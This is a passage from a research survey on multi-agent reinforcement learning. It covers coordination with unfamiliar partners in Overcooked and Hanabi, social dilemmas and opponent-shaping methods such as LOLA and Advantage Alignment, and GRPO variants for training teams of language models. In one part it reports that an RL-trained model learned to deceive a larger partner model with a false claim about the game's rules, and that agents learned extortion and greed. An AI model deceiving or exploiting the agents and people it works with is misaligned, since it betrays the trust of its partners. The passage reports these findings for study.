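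The weakness of type-based methods is that they rely on a predefined list of teammate types. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) traces the approach from HBA (2013), where experts designed the types, to PLASTIC (2017), which still prepared its responses for a fixed set. Newer methods learn more of this from data. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a recurrent network to estimate which known team and task the agent has joined, even when the agent observes only part of the environment. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns the types from data. During play, the agent adjusts its estimate of its partner's type by minimising regret, the reward it loses by responding to the wrong type.

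Modelling the partner more carefully doesn't always improve performance. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that, in a kitchen called Forced Coordination, an agent that modelled its partner did worse than one that had simply learned to play with a population of partners. The paper's explanation is that preparing for clumsy or uncooperative partners helps less when each cook must keep to a precise role.

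### Many kitchens instead of many partners

In the cross-environment training used by Jha and colleagues, an agent plays only with a copy of itself, not with a population of partners, but the kitchen changes from one episode to the next. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Memorising "go to the third square from the left" fails in the next kitchen, so the agent has to learn something more general about making soup with another cook.

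The experiments compared cross-environment training with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which adds randomness to the partner's moves and learns to predict them. All the methods trained for 3 billion steps. In 100 new kitchens, the two methods trained on a single kitchen scored zero. On the five standard layouts, the cross-environment agents had the highest average cross-play score, even though only the other agents had trained on those layouts.

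The result was less clear with people. Eighty participants, 40 on each of two standard layouts, scored higher with cross-environment agents than with Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than with E3T. They still rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to people will also go along with a poor plan.

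Changing the environment doesn't eliminate private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Cross-environment agents could handle new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the paper's own method, CECP. CECP first trains several self-play agents across many environments, then trains a new agent with them and earlier versions of them. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

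In an Overcooked study with 73 people, CECP scored higher than five other methods, including cross-environment training and Fictitious Co-Play. The study did not include E3T, the method that did best with people in 2025, so it is unclear whether CECP would beat it. The agent's internal state also contained an estimate of its partner's skill, which loosely matched how much Overcooked experience participants reported. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a weaker partner it tended to finish filling the other pot so that at least one soup would cook.

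### Does Overcooked test coordination?

An agent can fail with a new partner because the partner creates a situation the agent never saw in training, a problem that has little to do with conventions. For example, the agent may get stuck if its partner puts a plate on an unusual counter. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that this explains most failures in the original game.

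Researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten in a modified version. For the modified version, they let different agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started further self-play from those states. The agents in the modified version therefore saw situations that arise with unfamiliar partners, but never trained with such partners.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Modified: self-play | Modified: cross-play |
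|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five layouts already had practically no gap, and the modified starts nearly closed the gap in a third. The claim is too strong for the other two, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remain, although cross-play scores there more than doubled without any training with unfamiliar partners. Some of the success of Fictitious Co-Play and cross-environment training may have the same explanation, since clumsy partners and random kitchens also expose an agent to more situations.

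OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe. In some of them, that cook can press a button to show the recipe to the other for a small penalty, so the button is equivalent to the 0.9 lever. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by using a private code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest such kitchen, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Other-Play scored 122 and 4, and Fictitious Co-Play scored 64 and 46, though with a fairly small population. The modified starts helped little (156 and −17). No method eliminated the gap between the two scores in any of the six new kitchens.

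Most of these tests also involve only two players. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to three and five cooks, with some familiar and some unfamiliar teammates. Its training method did better than self-play.

### Language models as unfamiliar partners

Different language models learn from much of the same human-written text, so they might have the shared conventions that separately trained game agents lack.

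The evidence from Hanabi is encouraging. *LLM-Coordination* (2023) found that GPT-4-turbo coordinated well with unfamiliar agents that had learned to give literal hints, while SAD failed with them. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself. When given lists of each card's possible colours and numbers, the best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people.

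The researchers also mixed two models that had to keep track of the game themselves. Teams of Grok 3 mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams of o4-mini with one Grok 3 mini scored in between. SAD agents, by contrast, had fallen from 24 points to 2.5 when they changed partners. The language models had never trained together on Hanabi, so they had not developed private conventions that a new partner wouldn't know. However, this was only one pair of models, and the best Other-Play agents had scored 22 in two-player games with partners they had not trained with.

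Reinforcement learning can improve such models without self-play. Ramesh and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on another model's ratings of possible moves, which raised its Hanabi score by 7.5 points. The small model's success rate also rose from about 61 to 72 per cent in a different cooperative game, in which ten agents pick numbers that must add up to a hidden total.

In Overcooked, *LLM-Coordination* paired language models with imitations of human players, and the models matched or beat a specialised method on every layout but one. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer, visual version in which the best model completes 35 per cent of orders. Because one model controls both cooks, *DuoCook* tests planning rather than play with an unfamiliar partner.

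Simpler games show where shared training data stops helping. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees one of two animals and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Partners who have agreed on what the light means can earn 10 points, but strangers should remove the wall and earn a guaranteed 5.

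Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that pairs of different leading models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog", and each model described its own choice as natural or usual in its reasoning. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

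More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The two models tested on all nine such games had high failure rates in seven.

Pretraining seems to give models shared conventions when one option stands out for reasons that are common in text. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games that players can solve by picking the most obvious option. The models often did as well as people or better, but failed when the obvious choice depended on a sense of numbers or on culture. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) studied a game of describing abstract shapes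 to a partner. Pairs of people and pairs of models both developed shared descriptions, but mixed pairs did not. When two codes are equally sensible, as in Cat & Dog, broad pretraining gives a model reasons to choose either but no reliable way to know which its partner will choose.

Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same written principles of coordination. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog and earned 5 points, and they also did better in a range of other games. This approach resembles the original idea of zero-shot coordination, except that separate developers must agree to use a short text instead of a learning rule.

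## Learning to cooperate when interests differ

Two delivery firms that share a warehouse have no common reward to divide among their robots. MADDPG can train the robots with separate critics, but each robot is still trained to maximize only its own return, which may leave both firms worse off than if their robots cooperated.

Suppose the robots of both firms leave empty crates in the same aisle. Clearing its own crates costs a robot one minute, and crates left in the aisle cost the other firm's robot two. The table gives the minutes each robot loses, robot 1 first:

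| | Robot 2 clears | Robot 2 leaves crates |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 clears** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Robot 1 leaves crates** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) use in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Clearing crates is cooperation and leaving them is defection. Each robot saves a minute by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose two minutes each instead of the one they would lose if both cooperated.

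A two-player game is a social dilemma if each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to cooperating alone, and to an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, but still has a motive to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives, greed and fear, both of which are present in the prisoner's dilemma. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator brings more reward than cooperating with it, and fear means that a player who expects the other to defect loses less by defecting too.

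### Why learners defect even in a repeated game

If the robots meet every day, each can respond to what the other did before. The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a robot that always cooperates has a return of −1/(1 − γ). A robot that always defects loses nothing in the first round and two minutes in every later one, for a return of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is better if γ is above 1/2. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation doesn't help, because the robot saves one minute but loses two extra minutes in the next round. With γ = 0.96, as in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, the return is −25 for always cooperating and −48 for always defecting.

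Most partners react less reliably. Suppose robot 2 cooperates with probability p after robot 1 cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Cooperating costs robot 1 a minute now and raises the chance of saving two minutes next time by p − q, so it pays if

2γ(p − q) > 1

For tit-for-tat, p − q is 1, and with γ = 0.96, any gap above 0.52 is enough. But at the start of training, robot 2's moves hardly depend on robot 1's, so robot 1's gradient pushes it towards defection. Robot 2's gradient also pushes it towards defection, which lowers both p and q and closes whatever gap there was. Once both robots always defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

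Mutual tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium, but independent learners rarely reach it. Each update treats the partner's policy as fixed, and so ignores that answering cooperation with cooperation would teach the partner to cooperate. In 50 training runs with exact gradients by Foerster and colleagues, independent learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, which means they defected almost all the time.

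### Sequential social dilemmas

Clearing an aisle takes many steps, so a robot has to learn how to clear it as well as whether to. Cooperation and defection in a sequential social dilemma are therefore whole policies. To test whether a game is a sequential social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues trained some policies in conditions that encourage cooperation and others in conditions that encourage defection. They then played the policies against each other and checked whether the average payoffs formed a social dilemma.

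In the game Gathering, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. After 40 million steps of independent deep Q-learning, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly and much less where they were plentiful. Longer removals also made them more aggressive.

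Agents with a higher discount factor defected more, the opposite of what the tit-for-tat calculation suggests. Removing a rival brings a reward only later, and a higher discount factor gives later rewards more weight. These agents also acted on the current image alone, so they couldn't remember an attack and punish it.

The size of the neural network also affected how often agents defected, in a way that a payoff table alone can't predict. Larger networks defected more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the harder skill and two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it.

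### Changing the rewards

One remedy makes agents dislike unequal results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave each of N agents the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older ones gradually fade. The α term penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalises having more, like guilt. In a single round of the crate game, a defector finishes three minutes ahead of a cooperator, so any β above 1/3 outweighs the minute saved. Against a defector, however, defection is still the better choice, so guilt can sustain cooperation but may not start it.

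The experiments used groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned, and the group's total reward rose well above that of ordinary learners. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, where apples grow back only if others remain nearby, a single envious agent was enough to prevent overharvesting. It did so with fines, each of which took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, so the group lost a great deal of reward. Guilt avoided this loss, but it worked only when a large share of the group had it, because guilty agents are easy to exploit.

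Agents can also pay each other. If paying is just one more action, ordinary reinforcement learning struggles, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore train a separate payment network for each agent. The recipients update their policies on their own rewards plus the payments, everyone plays again, and the algorithm adjusts agent i's payments in the direction

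Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ

minus a term for their cost. Here ηᵢ are the parameters of agent i's payment network and θⱼ those of agent j's policy. The first factor measures how the payments changed j's policy, and the second how that policy affects i's own return.

In the two-player Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Agents that could reward each other came close to the maximum total of 9, and close to 8 in a version where two agents must pull the lever. In a two-player Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other picked the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

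Agents can also use the rewards they give others to exploit them. When one agent that could give rewards met an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. Their combined game reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Recipients can't refuse the rewards. The method also requires the recipients' policy parameters, or else their observations and rewards so that it can estimate those parameters. Estimating them made learning slower in the Escape Room.

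Contracts give both sides a say. In the crate game, the firms could agree that a robot that defects against a cooperator transfers two minutes to it. Defecting alone then yields −2 instead of 0, and cooperating alone yields −1 instead of −3, so cooperating is better whatever the other robot does. Both firms gain by signing, since each expects −2 without the contract and −1 with it. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onward) of a fully observed Markov game is socially optimal. They also found that contracts are difficult to learn to use in practice, and developed a training method, MOCA, to deal with this. The theorem does not cover a warehouse where robots see only part of the floor. Contracts also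 need somebody to enforce the transfers.

### Learning with the partner's next update in mind

LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, leaves the rewards alone and changes the update. An ordinary learner improves its return V¹(θ¹, θ²) against the partner's current parameters θ². A LOLA agent improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the partner's next learning step. The update is

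δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V² how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. If robot 1 starts to answer cooperation with cooperation, robot 2's gradient turns towards cooperating, and the second term gives robot 1 credit for that.

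Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round with exact gradients, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and −1.17 with gradients estimated from sampled games. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it received −1.28 and the learner −1.54, both better than under mutual defection. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

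These agents had access to each other's parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

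LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can steer the other without adapting in return, and proposes a version with consistent assumptions. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, SOS, which combines LOLA with a more stable variant that has strong convergence guarantees.

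### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment has a similar effect to LOLA without second derivatives. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced it and proved that LOLA does the same thing implicitly. An ordinary policy gradient weights agent 1's action at time t by A¹ₜ, its advantage over the expected result. Advantage Alignment uses the weight

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, A² is the partner's advantage, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose clearing the crates has an advantage of −1 for robot 1 and +2 for robot 2, and βγ = 1. If things have gone well for robot 1, so that the sum is +1, the weight is −1 + 2 = 1 and robot 1 learns to clear. If the sum is −1, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3 and it learns not to. The agent thus learns to help partners when its own results have been good and to withhold help when they have been bad.

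An agent needs its partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards. This is easy if one developer trains both agents, but rival firms would have to share their reward data.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of investment under climate risk. Agents trained with this method shared the cost of reducing the risk and paid only when the risk rose, while PPO agents invested too much and didn't coordinate. But the paper also shows that the method's update has a strong initial bias towards cooperation, which may explain some of its success. Good results in a social dilemma therefore don't prove that the agents have learned to influence each other.

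### Extortion and learning-aware agents

An agent that can watch its partner learn doesn't need the partner's parameters. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, let an agent play a series of episodes with a partner that updates its policy after each one. The agent remembers the whole series and maximises its total reward over it. Because the partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, one action can influence all B games in later episodes. The algorithm, COALA-PG, therefore credits each action with

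(1/B) × (remaining reward in this game + reward in all B games of later episodes)

An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current episode too much weight, and agents trained with it on the same network ended in defection.

Against ordinary learners, COALA-PG agents learned extortion. For example, robot 1 could extort robot 2 by cooperating with probability 0.6 after robot 2 cooperates and never after robot 2 defects. The gap of 0.6 is above the 0.52 needed to satisfy 2γ(p − q) > 1, so robot 2 does best to cooperate every time. In the long run, robot 1 loses 0.6 minutes per round and robot 2 loses 1.8, only slightly less than under mutual defection.

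When two extortionists meet, each makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, so both learn to cooperate more. In the experiments, extortion policies did turn into cooperation, but only when the learning-aware agents trained in groups that included ordinary learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent in them was observably learning from one episode to the next.

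This also helps explain how LOLA agents behave. Meulemans and colleagues found that they cooperate when they anticipate only a few of their partner's learning steps, but when they anticipate many, they try to extort each other and both do badly.

COALA-PG also performed best of the methods tested in a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can freeze each other. Its agents collected more, shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often. However, training requires long series of games with partners that are also learning.

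### Training against a mixed pool

A team at Google has since replaced the learning partners with a more varied set of fixed ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple agents with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learners weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves.

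The team's algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a small recurrent network to predict the next observation, action and reward. To act, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible move, and then chooses with probability

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) exp(βQ̂(x, a))

where x is the history of the game, p is the network's prediction of the agent's own next move, and Q̂ is the average simulated return. With the paper's β of 0.01, a move that promises 10 points more than an equally likely alternative rises only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The network then retrains on the new games, so the improved behaviour becomes the starting point for the next of 30 such phases.

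The agents converged to cooperation, as did agents trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic method. Both kinds of agent ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the simple partners from training or told the agents at the start of each game whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this as a chain of three steps and tested each separately. An agent trained only against the simple partners learned to identify its partner during a game and adapt to it. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting that adaptation. Two such extortionists, trained against each other, became cooperative, though some pairs of A2C agents later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

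The approach does not need access to the partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule, which removes the main practical objection to LOLA and Advantage Alignment. But the evidence comes from one two-player game with two actions, where randomly drawn partners cover a wide range of behaviour. In a warehouse, random policies would mostly collide with shelves, so a useful pool of partners would be much harder to build.

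### Melting Pot

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may still fail to cooperate with strangers, or be exploited by them. Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind, tests for this by placing trained agents in groups with others they have never met. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. A free-rider may do well in the minority but badly among copies of itself, and the reverse may be true of an unconditional cooperator.

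Several entries in a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot's mixed-motive games beat the standard baselines. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* later reported the best results so far on Commons Harvest, the suite's version of the apple-harvesting dilemma. Scores in such games also depend on ordinary skills such as finding apples, so they don't measure cooperation alone.

### Language models in social dilemmas

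Language models often cooperate before any training in these games, because they have learned from human text and human preferences. Piche and colleagues tested whether this cooperation survives reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, with each agent maximising its own reward. In all three of their games, every model ended up playing greedily.

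One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, two players receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each knows only its own. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1 point. They exchange messages, and then each claims some of the coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, and the average score is (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50. The models trained with GRPO told each other the truth about their hands, but then each claimed all ten coins.

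The researchers compared this with GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards, and with Advantage Alignment. These are the average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | With its own kind | Against greedy agents | Greedy agents' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated best but were also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint gain but lost little to greedy partners. They still took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to 37.1, so they were not altruistic.

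GRPO usually compares several answers to the same prompt, but conversations in a long game soon diverge. Piche and colleagues instead compared whole games that started from the same random seed. Without this change, Advantage Alignment scored only 27.0 in Trust-and-Split. In a second game, where players divide several kinds of items without talking, the agents became greedy unless they also played against earlier versions of themselves. Even with these opponents, the agents became greedy in every run when β was set to 0, which removes the Advantage Alignment term.

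The researchers also trained a Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer earned it more reward.

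The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed and produced malformed text. All the games had only two players.

General training can also change how models cooperate, even if it includes no social dilemma games. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each of seven open models: the pretrained model, the version fine-tuned on example answers, and a later version optimised for preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of seven social dilemmas and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

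When shown forty past rounds, the fine-tuned and optimised models cooperated less than the pretrained models. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others, the pretrained models cooperated 54 per cent of the time at the most favourable payoffs, compared with 16 per cent for the fine-tuned models and 12 per cent for the optimised ones. Averaged over the six games with two choices, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the pretrained models, 8.1 after fine-tuning and 10.9 after optimisation. This may be because a model that stops cooperating after a defection gives its partner a reason to stop too, and a longer record keeps the old defection visible.

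Most of this decline had already appeared after fine-tuning on examples, so reinforcement learning was not its main cause. The further drop after optimisation was small enough to be chance, and some of the optimised versions came from a preference method that does not use reinforcement learning. In the one model that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation again, although a longer history still reduced cooperation more than it did in the pretrained model.

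Tests with a single decision can miss such effects. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, the optimised versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones when they played only once, but slightly less often over 200 rounds.

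## Training language-model agents together

Most current methods for training teams of language models build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced for a single model. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. This comparison is harder to make in a team, where agents rarely receive the same prompt twice.

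### GRPO with one model

The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones, usually with PPO's clipping to limit the size of each update. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

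Using the group's mean instead of a critic saves a lot of computation, since a critic for a language model is usually another network of about the same size.

### What breaks in a team

Agents in a team have different jobs and therefore different prompts. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a search team in which a rewriter turns the question into search queries, a reranker picks the useful results, and an answerer writes the reply. Comparing the rewriter's query with the answerer's reply provides little useful feedback for training either agent.

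Prompts also differ between turns. Suppose a coder and a tester revise a program together, and the team attempts the same problem four times. By the second turn, the coder in one attempt may have a draft that passes nine out of ten tests, while the coder in another has a draft that doesn't run. If only the first program ends up correct, GRPO favours the first coder's revision, even if the second coder made the better repair.

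A shared score can also reward or penalize an agent for what its teammate did. Suppose a reasoner is meant to write a plan that a solver uses to answer, and four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the first run, the reasoner wrote nothing and the solver succeeded alone, but the reasoner still receives +1. In the third, the reasoner wrote a good plan but receives −1 because the solver made an arithmetic error. Such errors average out over many runs, as with the robot that spun in a corner, but each run of a language-model team takes a lot of compute.

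### MAGRPO: one joint reward

Multi-Agent GRPO, or MAGRPO, accepts the shared score. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model the team as a Dec-POMDP with one joint reward. The team completes a group of G runs, and the advantage at turn t of run g is

Aₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ = Rₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ − (1/G) Σ Rₜ

where Rₜ is the sum of the team's rewards from turn t to the end, and the sum runs over all G runs. Every agent uses this same number to update its own model. MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. It also leaves out clipping and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

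Amato identifies the method as the decentralised policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues from 2000, with a group average as its baseline. Peshkin and colleagues showed that when agents update their policies separately but simultaneously, the updates add up to the gradient of the joint policy. This result justifies giving every agent the same advantage.

In the coding experiments, one Qwen2.5-Coder-3B model (3 billion parameters) wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. In the one-turn version, neither saw the other's work. The table gives the percentage of tests the programs passed on HumanEval, a standard set of problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which Liu and colleagues built from problems that divide well between two programmers.

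| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3B models, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two untrained 3B models, one after the other | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training clearly helped the pair. The comparison with the single model is less fair, because the team that worked over several turns received error reports on its first attempt, while the single model answered only once. The agents also found different ways to cooperate, such as having the helper function do the main computation and the main function provide a fallback in case the helper failed.

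The gains on writing tasks look larger but are weaker evidence of better writing. Two Qwen3-1.7B models each summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. Training them together raised their reward from 23.2 to 94.5 per cent of the maximum. The reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of linking words, so training will raise it whether or not the summaries get better.

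*DecArena* (2026) uses a similar scheme for larger decentralised teams, giving each decision the relative reward of the whole run. It starts from a model fine-tuned on examples and, unlike MAGRPO, penalises moving far from that model.

### AT-GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, restore GRPO's original condition. Their method, AT-GRPO, compares only answers by the same agent at the same turn of the same run. If the team simply completed four separate runs, each such group would contain one answer after the first turn, with nothing to compare it to. AT-GRPO therefore branches during the run:

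1. When an agent's turn comes, it writes four candidate messages from the same prompt.
2. The algorithm scores all four and calculates their advantages within that group.
3. The team continues from the candidate with the highest score, and the next agent writes its own four.

For two agents and four turns, this takes 32 messages, as many as four complete runs, but yields eight valid comparisons instead of one.

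Each candidate's reward is r = α r_team + r_local, with α = 1 in all the experiments. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the program's pass rate on reference tests. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. The local reward discourages the tester from idling, but someone has to design one for every role. The method also needs a score for each unfinished step. A deployed team has no reference tests for selecting its best draft, so it has to continue from generally worse drafts than it did in training.

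These are Qwen3-8B's accuracies in per cent. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for schools.

| Task | One agent, GRPO | Team, untrained | Team, plain GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO, shared model | Team, AT-GRPO, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
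| Plan-Path | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the planning results as a rise from 14.0–47.0 per cent for a single agent trained with GRPO to 96.0–99.5 per cent for a team. The first range covers Sokoban and Plan-Path, but the 99.5 comes from Sudoku, where the single agent scored 54.0. Much of the rise comes from the team's design, because one of its agents writes and runs search programs and the single agent has no such partner. On Plan-Path, a team trained with plain GRPO did as well as one trained with AT-GRPO.

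The fairer test of the algorithm is the comparison with plain GRPO in the same team. AT-GRPO beat plain GRPO by a huge margin on Sokoban and a substantial one on AIME. On all four coding and maths tasks in the table, the team trained with plain GRPO did worse than the untrained team. Zhao and colleagues blame the mixed comparisons, which they say bias the advantages. An average taken from other runs doesn't depend on the answer in question, so subtracting it should mostly add noise rather than bias. However, enough noise can also ruin training.

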